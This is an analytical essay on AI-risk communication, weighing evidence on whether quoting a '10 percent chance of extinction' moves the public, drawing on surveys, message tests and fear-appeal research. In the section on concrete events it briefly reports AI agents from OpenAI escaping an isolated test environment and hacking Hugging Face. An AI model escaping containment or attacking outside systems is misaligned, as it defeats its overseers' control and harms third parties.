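In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 people one of four short texts each and asked whether it had affected their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for federal regulation. Seventy-nine percent said they were more concerned, and 81 percent said they were more supportive. These are the most impressive figures in this literature, but they are among the weakest evidence. The answer options included three degrees of "more" and only one of "less", there was no control group, and a fifth of the participants were Wilson's friends and family.

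Wilson's pilot is still somewhat relevant because one of its four texts included a probability. The text stated that most of about 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 5 percent chance of extinction or other catastrophic outcomes. Wilson scored answers from −1 ("less concerned") to 3 ("much more concerned").

| Text | Average time on survey | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
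| Experts are worried (includes 5 percent) | 1 min 37 s | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| AI takes its goals literally | 3 min 5 s | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Analogy of a child hiring an adult | 3 min 11 s | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Story of gradual loss of control | 4 min 11 s | 1.88 | 2.04 |

The expert text, which included the 5 percent figure, did about as well as the two explanations of how AI could go wrong, in half the time. The story did best. Wilson reports that, with 25 people per text, all these differences could be due to chance. The expert text also contained other material, such as famous signatories of an open letter and forecasts of when AI would surpass humans. Wilson did not test a version without the number, so readers could have been responding to any of these things.

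### Readers who are hard to move

At Harvard, the people who knew most about AI risk changed their estimates least. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, Field (2025) looked for the same effect among 111 people who work on AI or have graduate training in it. Participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four texts. Three of the texts were an excerpt in which Stuart Russell summarises the case for concern, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which deals mostly with other technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used as the baseline, was a Wired article on preventing malicious use of AI that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI.

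Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Field suggests that experts hold stable worldviews, with some seeing AI as a controllable tool and others as an agent that may escape control. That may be so, but this part of the survey can't establish it because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. If only the answers given after the reading are compared, groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of about one point on the five-point scale, nearly four times the effect in the first headline experiment. Answers from before the reading help somewhat, but the warnings could still have affected experts as much as the general public without Field detecting it.

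The participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing of the four. When Field asked what was implausible about the readings, one person complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events" and others objected to extending trend lines into the future. Citing a 10 percent chance of extinction would not answer either complaint, because the figure adds no evidence and does not explain how extinction would happen.

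Objections from the general public are better documented. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk and 26 percent disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, it later asked a new sample of 1,101 people whether they agreed and why, then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed.

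| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities are more important | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will control AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

Some people gave more than one reason, and others gave none that fit these categories. An expert estimate directly addresses only one of the three main objections, that AI won't cause extinction. About 80 people, or 7 percent of the whole sample, raised that objection. Some of them would presumably reconsider if they learned that thousands of researchers take the possibility seriously.

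The 10 percent figure is less persuasive to people who think the danger is real but distant. One respondent had written a school or college paper on the dangers of AI in 1984 and noted that humanity was still here 39 years later. Another couldn't get Siri to take down a text message. Without a date, such people can assume that the whole 10 percent falls in the next century. The version with a ten-year deadline addresses this, but it relies on the views of individuals such as Hinton and Hubinger.

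Many of the people with other priorities objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which the statement had invited. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Among younger people, 43 percent raised other priorities, often climate change, compared with 28 percent of older people. Giving a probability could persuade people that AI belongs in the same class as nuclear war, or it could backfire by prompting them to ask what the odds of nuclear war are.

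Rethink Priorities warns that the reasons people give for their opinions may be rationalisations, so answering an objection may leave them just as opposed. The organisation recommended an experiment to compare messages that mention extinction with messages about severe harm more generally, because it suspected that mentioning extinction makes a warning less believable. The respondents who ranked existential risk last in Trippenbach and colleagues' research may have found it hard to believe, or may have cared more about jobs and children.

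### The public's own estimate

Many listeners already put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 percent or more, although campaigners who cite that figure usually assume their listeners' estimates are lower. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, the median answer was around 15 percent and the most common answer was about 1 percent. The public therefore seems to include a large group who consider the danger negligible and a still larger group who, at least when surveyed, put it above 10 percent.

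If people adjust towards the experts' number, those who started below 10 percent should raise their estimates and those who started above it should lower theirs. Suppose the two groups are equal in size, and support for a pause rises by 5 points in the first and falls by 5 points in the second. The average effect is zero, and a researcher running a simple experiment would wrongly conclude that nobody had paid attention to the number.

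High estimates also coexist with little worry. In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey that Wilson cites, 22 percent of American adults thought extinction from AI within 50 years at least moderately likely, yet only about one in ten worried a lot about AI's negative effects in daily life, and 72 percent worried little or not at all. Wilson infers that people haven't grasped the implications of what they believe, but they may not really believe it. Someone who has never thought about the question may answer "15 percent" to express uncertainty and forget about it a minute later. An expert estimate of 10 percent could still alarm that person, because it is the considered view of informed people rather than a guess.

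Survey results give this second reading some support. When Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults in 2024 to name three likely causes of extinction, an estimated 9 percent of the public would have named AI. When YouGov offered a list of causes the year before, 17 percent picked it. Some people evidently find the danger plausible once somebody mentions it but would not have thought of it themselves, so an extinction warning can affect them just by mentioning the danger, with or without a number.

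Fewer people are now in that position. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the share of Americans who named AI or something similar in answer to an open question like the British one. The share rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 15 percent in April 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in the latest survey. Each survey had only about 300 participants, but the last increase is too large to be due to chance. The headline experiments date from the first half of 2024, so a warning today reaches more people who have heard it before. If they respond like the Harvard audience, their views will shift less.

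### How to test the number itself

In a direct test, one group would read that AI researchers warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Three other groups would read that some AI researchers see a chance of it, with the figure given as 1 percent, 10 percent or 50 percent depending on the group. Every version would mention researchers, to keep the authority behind the warning the same. The word "some" would keep the versions with figures truthful, because individual estimates range that widely.

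The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose 50 percent of people support a pause after reading the warning without a number, and the researchers want to notice if "10 percent" raises this to 55. The required size of each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)^2

where p1 and p2 are the two levels of support. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size, which researchers call 80 percent power. With 0.50 and 0.55, the first factor is 7.84, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.2475 = 0.4975, and the squared difference is 0.0025. The result is 1,560 people per group, or 6,240 in all.

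A 5-point effect is optimistic. Reading five headlines rather than none moved beliefs by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and in this experiment both groups would read a warning, with only a few words different between them. Detecting a smaller effect would require far larger groups.

| Change to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Support for a pause from 50 to 55 percent | 1,560 |
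| The same, allowing for comparisons of 10 percent with all three other versions | 2,080 |
| Support for a pause from 50 to 52 percent | 9,800 |
| Signatures on a real petition from 3 to 4 percent | 5,300 |

Money is not the main obstacle. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 respondents on Prolific, or $1.57 each for about three minutes. At that price, the basic experiment would cost just under $10,000, and the version with a real petition about $33,000.

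Researchers should also ask participants for their own estimate of extinction risk, preferably a week or two earlier, so that the question doesn't prompt them to think in percentages when they read the warning. They could then check whether "10 percent" raises support among people whose estimates were lower and reduces it among people whose estimates were higher. If support rose by 5 points in one camp and fell by 5 in the other, and the camps were equal in size, the basic 1,560 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. After the warning, participants should estimate the risk again and rate how believable the message was. If a 50 percent version failed, these answers would help researchers tell whether readers thought it absurd or believed it and gave up, which would call for different responses.

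Comparing the effects of the three probabilities would help show how people process them, but only if a fifth group read no warning. Suppose the 10 percent version raised support by 5 points over that group. If people weight probabilities as they do in money gambles, the 1 percent version should raise support by about 1 point and the 50 percent version by about 13. If they largely neglect probability, all three versions should raise it by 5 or 6 points. Groups of 1,560 people would be large enough to distinguish these two patterns easily. They would be too small to reliably detect a threshold pattern in which the 1 percent version has half the effect of the 10 percent version, because distinguishing a 2.5-point increase from a 5-point increase takes about 6,200 people per group.

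## The argument that abstract future danger does not move the public

Some people who fear that AI could end humanity think campaigners should stop leading with that fear. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. AI also ranks low among the problems people think important, so politicians have little reason to act on it. They conclude that warnings of extinction will not build a movement, and that campaigners should start with harms people already recognise, such as lost jobs and children's attachment to chatbots.

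The first three premises come from general psychology. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that applying such theories to AI is "inferential", since they have no experiments showing these mechanisms at work in AI warnings. Even if a premise is true of extinction warnings in general, it might give no reason to leave out the 10 percent figure.

### Reminders of death

The first premise draws on terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in 1986. They argued that people manage their fear of death through beliefs that give life meaning, such as a religion or loyalty to a nation. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something unpleasant but harmless. The researchers then compare how the two groups judge people who uphold or violate their values. In a 1989 study, 22 judges in Arizona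 set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Those who had first answered questions about their own death set an average bail of $455, compared with $50 for the others.

The theory's record is mixed. In 2010, Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 experiments and found a fairly strong average effect, but such an average is too high if researchers leave their failures unpublished. Klein and colleagues, who had failed to replicate the film-star experiment, later repeated a 1994 study in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants. In the original study, thinking about death had increased American students' preference for an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it. Klein's team found no such effect, even in laboratories that followed advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory dispute how the team analysed the data, but the evidence is too uncertain to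 base a campaign strategy on.

Even if the theory is right, it doesn't predict apathy. The judges who thought about death became harsher towards someone who had broken the rules. A reminder of extinction might likewise make people angrier at AI companies, or at protesters who seem to attack progress. The premise best fits the theory's claim that people first push conscious thoughts of death away, for example by telling themselves that it is a long way off. The 17 laboratories did not test that claim, and it is plausible that some people scroll past a warning about extinction to avoid thinking about death.

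None of this helps to predict how people will respond to a probability. The participants thought about their own death, which is certain, whereas people may be able to reduce a 10 percent chance of extinction. The theory gives no reason to expect people to avoid "10 percent" more than "1 percent". A bare percentage is also a less vivid reminder of death than a description of everyone dying, so a campaigner who accepts this premise should, if anything, prefer the number.

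### Growth that people underestimate

The evidence for the second premise is much better. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series of rapidly growing numbers. In some versions, two-thirds of the answers were less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

Suppose an AI system's ability doubles every four months. After three years it has doubled nine times and is 512 times its starting level. Someone who sees the first doubling and expects the same absolute gain every four months would predict 10 times the starting level.

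Other researchers have found the same error outside the laboratory. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman reported in 2009 that households underestimating compound interest borrow more and save less. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans underestimated how fast the virus would spread, and that correcting this mistake raised support for social distancing. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people make smaller errors when they read how long a quantity takes to double instead of its growth rate, so campaigners can reduce the bias by changing how they describe growth.

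This premise is closer to an argument for the 10 percent figure than against it. Someone who hears an expert's estimate doesn't have to extrapolate, because the expert has already tried to. The bias could still make the estimate hard to believe, or lead people to assume the danger is much further off than the expert thinks.

People can also doubt forecasts of rapid progress because they distrust the speaker, even if they don't misjudge growth. A commenter on *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* describes employees whose bosses make them use AI tools that don't work and then hold them responsible for the failures. To these employees, anyone who says AI is improving fast sounds like their boss, so a clearer graph would not persuade them. The comment is from 2025, and better tools may have reduced the resentment since then.

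### Dangers without a personal connection

The third premise rests on the self-reference effect. In 1977 T. B. Rogers, Nicholas Kuiper and W. S. Kirker asked participants different questions about a list of adjectives, such as whether a word meant the same as another or whether it described them. Participants later remembered the words best when they had considered whether the words described them. Cynthia Symons and Blair Johnson confirmed the effect in a 1997 review of many such experiments. But the effect concerns memory, and a person can remember a warning without acting on it.

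The danger of extinction also seems personal. Most public dangers kill a few people, so each listener can expect to be spared, but extinction would kill everyone alive at the time. A 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade therefore gives nearly every listener about a 10 percent chance of being killed by AI in that time. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident is only about 1 percent. A campaigner could make the message personal by saying there is "a one-in-ten chance that AI kills you". This wording fits estimates like Hinton's, but not the survey of AI researchers, which has no deadline and includes outcomes that people survive.

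Extinction does lack a connection to daily life. A parent can picture a child confiding in a chatbot, and an accountant can picture software doing the accounts, but nobody has known a victim of human extinction. This version of the premise is more convincing, although the 1977 experiment doesn't test it.

Trippenbach and colleagues' own audience research points to a large group of people who care about more than themselves. For Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), they sorted more than 10,000 survey respondents in the United States and Europe into twenty groups by attitude and highlighted two that are unusually likely to take civic action. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people, protest much more than average and worry about their own jobs. "World Guardians", the larger group at about 31 million, feel that their jobs are fairly safe but are almost twice as likely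 as the average respondent to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations.

### Psychological distance

Psychological distance is a broader version of the same idea. An event can feel distant in time, place, likelihood or relation to oneself, and the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman argue that people think about distant events more abstractly. Extinction from AI can seem distant in all four ways because it has no date or location, sounds unlikely, and is described as a threat to humanity rather than to particular people.

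Researchers have studied this argument mostly in relation to climate change. Alexa Spence, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon found in a British survey that people who felt closer to climate change were generally more concerned about it. But worry may itself make a danger feel closer. Anne van Valkengoed, Goda Perlaviciute and Linda Steg reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that most people already see climate change as near, and that making it feel nearer in experiments does not consistently lead to more action. Distance is therefore a weaker barrier than many campaigners believe.

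Of the psychological premises, this one has the clearest implications for a stated probability, because likelihood is one kind of psychological distance. Raising the figure from 1 to 10 percent should make extinction feel closer, and so should adding "within a decade". A researcher could test this with four versions of the same warning: one with neither detail, one with only the probability, one with only the deadline, and one with both. If the deadline had most of the effect, campaigners who quote the survey result, which gives no deadline, would be leaving out the more useful number.

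### AI's low place among public problems

Trippenbach and colleagues support their fourth premise, about salience, with Google search data as well as the ranking that put AI below war and unemployment. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. They barely changed around the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England that November. A smaller peak in August 2025 coincided with a far larger surge in searches for "AI suicide", after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California.

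People search for things in the news, and a teenager's death is more newsworthy than an ongoing danger. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that search data are volatile and do not necessarily predict lasting mobilisation.

Low salience is also a problem for every message about AI, including messages about jobs. If people rank AI below unemployment, a campaign about AI and unemployment has to persuade them that the two are linked. The ranking shows that campaigning on AI is hard, but it doesn't show which subject campaigners should choose.

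The premise may also be out of date. In 2026 IPPR, a British think tank, said that public concern about AI was rising sharply and that people now saw the technology as one of the biggest global risks. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people in the UK were worried about AI's economic effects. People can worry about AI without ranking it among the most important issues, so the second result doesn't show that it had become a higher priority for them.

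The same survey casts doubt on the idea that future dangers do not move people. Nearly six in ten agreed with Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Like Hinton's 10 percent estimate, that prediction carries an insider's authority and gives a number and a deadline for a harm that has not happened yet. People seem able to accept such a forecast when they can easily imagine the loss.

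### How the message test produced a ranking

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their argument in the MaxDiff survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Their 18 messages covered jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They kept the messages similar in length but varied the tactics, which included stating a risk, appealing to consensus and telling a story.

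Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages, or 60 places shared among 18 messages. On average, each message therefore appeared 60 / 18 = 3.3 times per person, and each theme, which had three messages, appeared ten times. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,540 times.

The simplest way to turn the choices into a score is

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

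The table applies this to three invented messages.

| Message | Shown | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,540 | 1,200 | 600 | +0.17 |
| B | 3,540 | 885 | 885 | 0 |
| C | 3,540 | 700 | 1,150 | −0.13 |

People pick one "most" and one "least" from every set, so the scores average zero if all the messages appear equally often. A negative score means that a message did worse than its competitors, but it doesn't show whether the message put people off. Message C has the lowest score of the three, yet people picked it as the most compelling of the four messages in its set about one time in five.

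Analysts often use a statistical model instead. It gives each message an appeal, u, and assumes that the chance of someone choosing message 1 from a set of four is

e^u1 / (e^u1 + e^u2 + e^u3 + e^u4)

If every message becomes more appealing by the same amount c, each term is multiplied by e^c, which cancels out, so the choices don't change. We therefore can't infer from existential risk ranking last how many people a message about it would move.

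### What came first and last

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, which did well whatever the tactic. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and those about existential risk had the lowest average score.

Trippenbach and colleagues' summary calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in their own breakdown it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. This exception is a reason for caution about the claim, though it may be due to chance, since that age group had only about 125 people if the sample matched the adult population.

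The ranking also fits the contrast between concrete and abstract dangers less neatly than Trippenbach and colleagues suggest. Most Americans have seen inequality or poor mental health first-hand, and very few have experienced an attack with weapons of mass destruction. Yet messages about these weapons did better than messages about either problem. Trippenbach and colleagues think current fears about global security raised the score, which is probably right. But it means a message about a remote catastrophe can do reasonably well when the news makes the catastrophe seem possible. Job losses from AI were mostly a future danger too, since American unemployment stood at 4.2 percent.

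Each theme had three messages, so a single badly worded one can greatly lower the theme's average. The mental health average was pulled down by the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme would have averaged zero, the same as the average message. The result for existential risk also depends on three sentences, and other writers might have produced better ones.

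The test varied the messages' theme and tactic, not whether they included a probability, so a low score for a message that included one does not establish that the probability was the reason.

### From a ranking to a strategy

Trippenbach and colleagues asked people which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. But people predict their own actions poorly, as the gap between intended and actual signing in Battiston and colleagues' survey shows.

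The strongest reason for doubt comes from Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own employment with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. The jobs theme won the message test, but most of the people it worries may not act politically, and a MaxDiff survey can't detect that.

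Respondents also read extinction warnings alongside rival messages about jobs and children. This comparison helps a campaigner choose one subject for a leaflet, but it is less informative about how people respond to an extinction warning on its own. Hoes and Gilardi compared people who read extinction headlines with people who did not. They also found that people considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe, but the extinction headlines still changed beliefs.

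Trippenbach and colleagues had an interest in the result. They wrote the paper with the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants to make responsible AI a public priority. Three months before the test, the Seismic Foundation had announced that people see AI as making their lives worse in deeply personal ways. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but the same team wrote the messages for the themes it favoured and for the one it advised against, and people tend to write better slogans for causes they believe will work. A fairer test would let PauseAI or ControlAI write the three messages about extinction.

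Years of warnings had produced no mass movement by 2025. This suggests that warnings are not enough by themselves. It is weaker evidence that extinction is the wrong subject, because the groups spreading the message were tiny and had little time. Campaigners against nuclear weapons did build a mass movement around a catastrophe that had never happened.

### The case for saying it plainly

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives nearly the opposite advice in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay that predates his 2025 book. He thinks people who believe AI could kill everyone should say so, loudly and often, because listeners treat the belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. A confident speaker can also point out that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies share the concern, and ask sceptics what they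 know that these people don't.

Soares also thinks that modest proposals undermine serious warnings, because it seems strange to ask for annual reports if everyone is about to die. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that by his account more or less required AI companies to file yearly safety reports. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. A friend who had helped draft the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, but Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because politicians took it for an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry. He acknowledges that the veto fits both explanations.

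His main evidence is the response to the book, which says bluntly that superintelligence would kill everyone. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one declined for lack of time. Most people with whom the two had a slight personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also endorsed it. Most celebrities they emailed without an introduction did not reply, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment.

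The endorsements are decent evidence that intelligent outsiders don't dismiss a blunt warning, but weak evidence about whether one mobilises the public. The endorsers were prominent people who received a book-length argument, and endorsing a book is a small commitment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately but would not do so in public, which Soares finds frustrating. Even people who are persuaded do not always give their support openly.

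No one has really tested the two strategies against each other. Trippenbach and colleagues compared short written messages, so their results can't show what a confident speaker adds, and Soares made no comparison. An experimenter could have the same person give a frank talk to one randomly chosen audience and a more guarded talk to another, then offer both audiences the same petition.

By Soares's advice, people should use the 10 percent slogan only if they think the risk is 10 percent. Someone who thinks it is 90 percent but says 10 because it sounds reasonable is watering down a belief to make it acceptable, which Soares calls cowardice. Hinton comes close to this by usually keeping his own, higher estimate to himself.

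### A concrete event in place of an authority

Campaigners can make extinction less abstract without changing the subject. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* suggests a message about "greedy corporations getting us all killed in the pursuit of power", which names a culprit and a motive that people already understand. Others are changing who delivers the message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (April 2026) described a gathering in Berkeley where people who normally make videos about romance novels or tech tips learned how to warn their followers that AI could wipe out humanity.

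A real incident may help more than either. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI. Both rounds were designed to start with current concerns, such as jobs and children, before moving on to catastrophe. In the first round, in late July, the case for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

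Before the second round, in August, more details emerged about how AI agents from OpenAI had escaped their isolated test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of this incident, and reports that it had a sizable persuasive effect. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. They began to mention films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and no longer treated future dangers as scaremongering. Fortune (2026) offers a similar explanation for why a warning of extinction spread unusually far that September.

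The first round should worry anyone who relies on the 10 percent figure, because people must also trust insiders to believe it. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory has reported better results from appeals to authority, and says a leading professor on a trusted news channel works best. Both findings could be right, because an executive who warns about his own product is easier to suspect of marketing than a professor.

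Engagious's comparison is limited because focus groups are small, the firm did not assign people at random to the two scripts, and it changed other things between them as well. The second script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the complaint that AI makes people dumber with the more popular one that it is dehumanising. The Hugging Face incident shows that AI agents can break out of a test and do things that would be crimes if humans did them, but listeners still have to accept a large further step to believe that such agents can kill everyone.

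### Whether recruits come round

The order of the messages in Engagious's first round bears on the dispute over recruiting people through nearer harms. Participants heard about current problems first, and many still found catastrophe implausible. Agreeing about jobs or data centres did not automatically lead them to accept the larger danger.

A PauseAI organiser came to a similar view through experience. The organiser had expected people who supported a pause for any reason to eventually worry about extinction too, much as people who become vegan for environmental reasons often adopt the moral ones later. The organiser persuaded the administrators of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with about 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. After about a year of doubts, the organiser decided that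 extinction should come first in everything the group does.

The organiser still sees a use for current events. PauseAI protested because, in its view, Google DeepMind had broken safety commitments from an international summit in Seoul. The alleged breach gave people a reason to protest that week, but the signs, speeches and a comic sketch all presented extinction as a main reason to care about it.

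This experience counts against the assumption that nearer harms make recruiting easy. It is little evidence of whether recruits change their minds, because the artists never joined. They may have seen no reason to support a group whose main concern was not theirs. But another PauseAI organiser estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances. To find out whether joining changes their minds, PauseAI could ask new members what worries them most and ask again a year later. It would also have to follow similar people who did not join, because the public's concern about AI is changing too.

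Survey evidence gives the hopeful view some support. Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological research for a general audience, asked people about 16 different concerns about AI. A factor analysis, which looks for patterns in how answers vary together, found that one factor accounted for about half of the variation. People who worry about one problem with AI therefore tend to worry about others. Someone recruited through concern about jobs is probably more open to the extinction argument than a random member of the public, but the correlation doesn't show that making people more worried about one problem makes them more worried about the rest.

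Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about nearer harms will lead to laws that also reduce larger dangers, so their strategy does not strictly require persuading anyone of those dangers. Outrage over suicides linked to chatbots, for instance, could produce mandatory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same measures against catastrophic risks. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate campaigns about air quality, biodiversity and energy eventually merged into one cause.

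In the first round of Engagious groups, participants supported all six proposed policies, including government testing and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This fits the argument better than it fits the hope that warnings of extinction will persuade people. For measures like these, campaigners may not need to convince the public about the risk of extinction.

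A campaign about present harms may not win a pause. Age limits and content warnings for chatbots might satisfy people who are angry about suicides without stopping a company from building superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could stall at such measures or provoke a backlash from the industry. Suppose 700 of a campaign's 1,000 supporters joined over jobs and 300 over extinction. A government could win over most of the 700 by offering generous protection to displaced workers, without slowing AI. The wider coalition would therefore start larger but be easier to break up.

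### Choosing messages by what sways people

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) says they trouble him more than people who sincerely fear extinction, whom he respects but deeply disagrees with. He was responding to a large British study in which extinction warnings largely failed, while warnings about AI's use in warfare and its damage to the environment did better. He expects a flood of campaigns on those themes, whatever their merits.

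Ng thinks such campaigns lead to bad laws. He argues that data centres use resources efficiently and that restricting them would harm the environment. He also claims that oil companies spent years stoking fear of nuclear energy, and that this held back nuclear power and caused millions of premature deaths from air pollution. His examples are one-sided and don't prove that fears about AI are exaggerated, but they show how a message can be effective and still harm the public.

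A campaigner who sincerely worries about both jobs and extinction does nothing dishonest by mentioning jobs first, just as a doctor may mention heart disease before cancer when advising a patient to stop smoking. Trippenbach and colleagues also state their reasons in a public paper. A campaigner is harder to defend if they ask people to sign a petition about data centres' water use but would want the same pause if the centres used no water. The signers would be supporting an aim the campaigner has not told them about, and if they found out, they might distrust the next warning too.

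Campaigns that talk only about extinction still have this problem. Ben's Bites, summarising the critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt's work, reports that groups such as the Existential Risk Observatory and the Campaign for AI Safety have tested which wording best convinces people that AI could kill everyone. "Dangerous AI" apparently did better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. Choosing a clearer word for a sincere belief seems harmless, but choosing the survey question that gave 10 percent over the one that gave 5, because 10 sounds more alarming, is much closer to what Ng objects to.

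## What fear appeals and earlier movements show about action

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. Public health campaigners used fear appeals long before anyone warned that AI could end humanity, and psychologists have tested them in hundreds of experiments. They usually describe a danger and something to do about it, but the 10 percent slogan describes only the danger.

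### How fear leads to action or denial

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, set out an influential theory called the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, partly to explain why some fear appeals fail. According to *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995), people who hear a warning first judge how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message.

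People who think a threat is serious then judge efficacy, meaning whether they can take an action and whether it would reduce the threat. Someone worried about skin cancer who believes that sunscreen prevents it, and that they can remember to put it on, deals with the danger by buying sunscreen. Someone who thinks it is too late for sunscreen to help deals with the fear instead, by refusing to think about cancer, denying the risk or resenting whoever brought it up.

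In Witte's model, people act on a danger as long as they think their ability to avert it outweighs the threat. Suppose someone rates their ability at 5 out of 10. Raising their rating of the threat from 2 to 4 makes them more likely to act, but raising it to 7 takes them past what Witte calls the critical point, and they start to deny the danger instead. If this is right, a campaigner who moves from "10 percent" to "99 percent" could lose people who believed the smaller number and were ready to help.

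Witte observes that messages about the likelihood and severity of a danger often leave out what to do about it, and she thinks this may be a main reason people react badly to them. Her example is a French poll taken near two nuclear power stations after the Chernobyl accident. On average, 11 percent of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 percent wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened.

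Witte's model only partly applies to political campaigns. She wrote for officials who want the public to take sensible precautions, so she counts angry protests by the neighbours of a nuclear reactor as a way of coping with fear. PauseAI, however, recommends angry protest. The model can help explain why frightened people do nothing, but it is less useful for predicting whether those who act will protest.

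### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. Each study compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a frightening message with those of people who received a milder message, a neutral one or none.

The average effect was d = 0.29, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. A typical person who got the frightening message scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group, rather than the 50 percent expected if the message had no effect.

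| Studies | Samples | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 248 | 0.29 |
| Message included an efficacy statement | 92 | 0.43 |
| Message had no efficacy statement | 154 | 0.21 |
| Recommended a one-time action | 82 | 0.43 |
| Recommended a repeated action | 166 | 0.21 |
| Participants were university students | 145 | 0.34 |
| Participants came from the general population | 45 | 0.14 |

Fear appeals worked about twice as well when they told people that the recommended action was effective or that they could carry it out. They also worked without such a statement, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which they backfired. None of the predictions they tested from terror management theory held up, which further weakens the argument that reminders of death drive people away.

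They also looked for a point at which more fear stops helping. Across 21 samples, very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05), but the plausible range was wide (−0.34 to 0.24), so they could be somewhat better or worse. The best guess is that the effect levels off. A campaigner who has already said that AI could kill everyone may have little to gain from making the description more frightening.

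Messages that stressed only how severe a harm was had no reliable effect on behaviour, with a plausible range from −0.08 to 0.42. When messages also stressed the reader's own risk, the plausible range for the effect was 0.24 to 0.63. The ranges overlap, so the difference could be due to chance, but it gives campaigners some reason to mention likelihood.

In one of the studies, both versions of a message said that one woman in fourteen would develop breast cancer, a risk of about 7 percent. The version meant to make readers feel at risk added that any woman might get it and that "You also run that risk!" The researchers evidently didn't expect the number alone to seem personal. A bare "10 percent chance of extinction" resembles the version without the addition.

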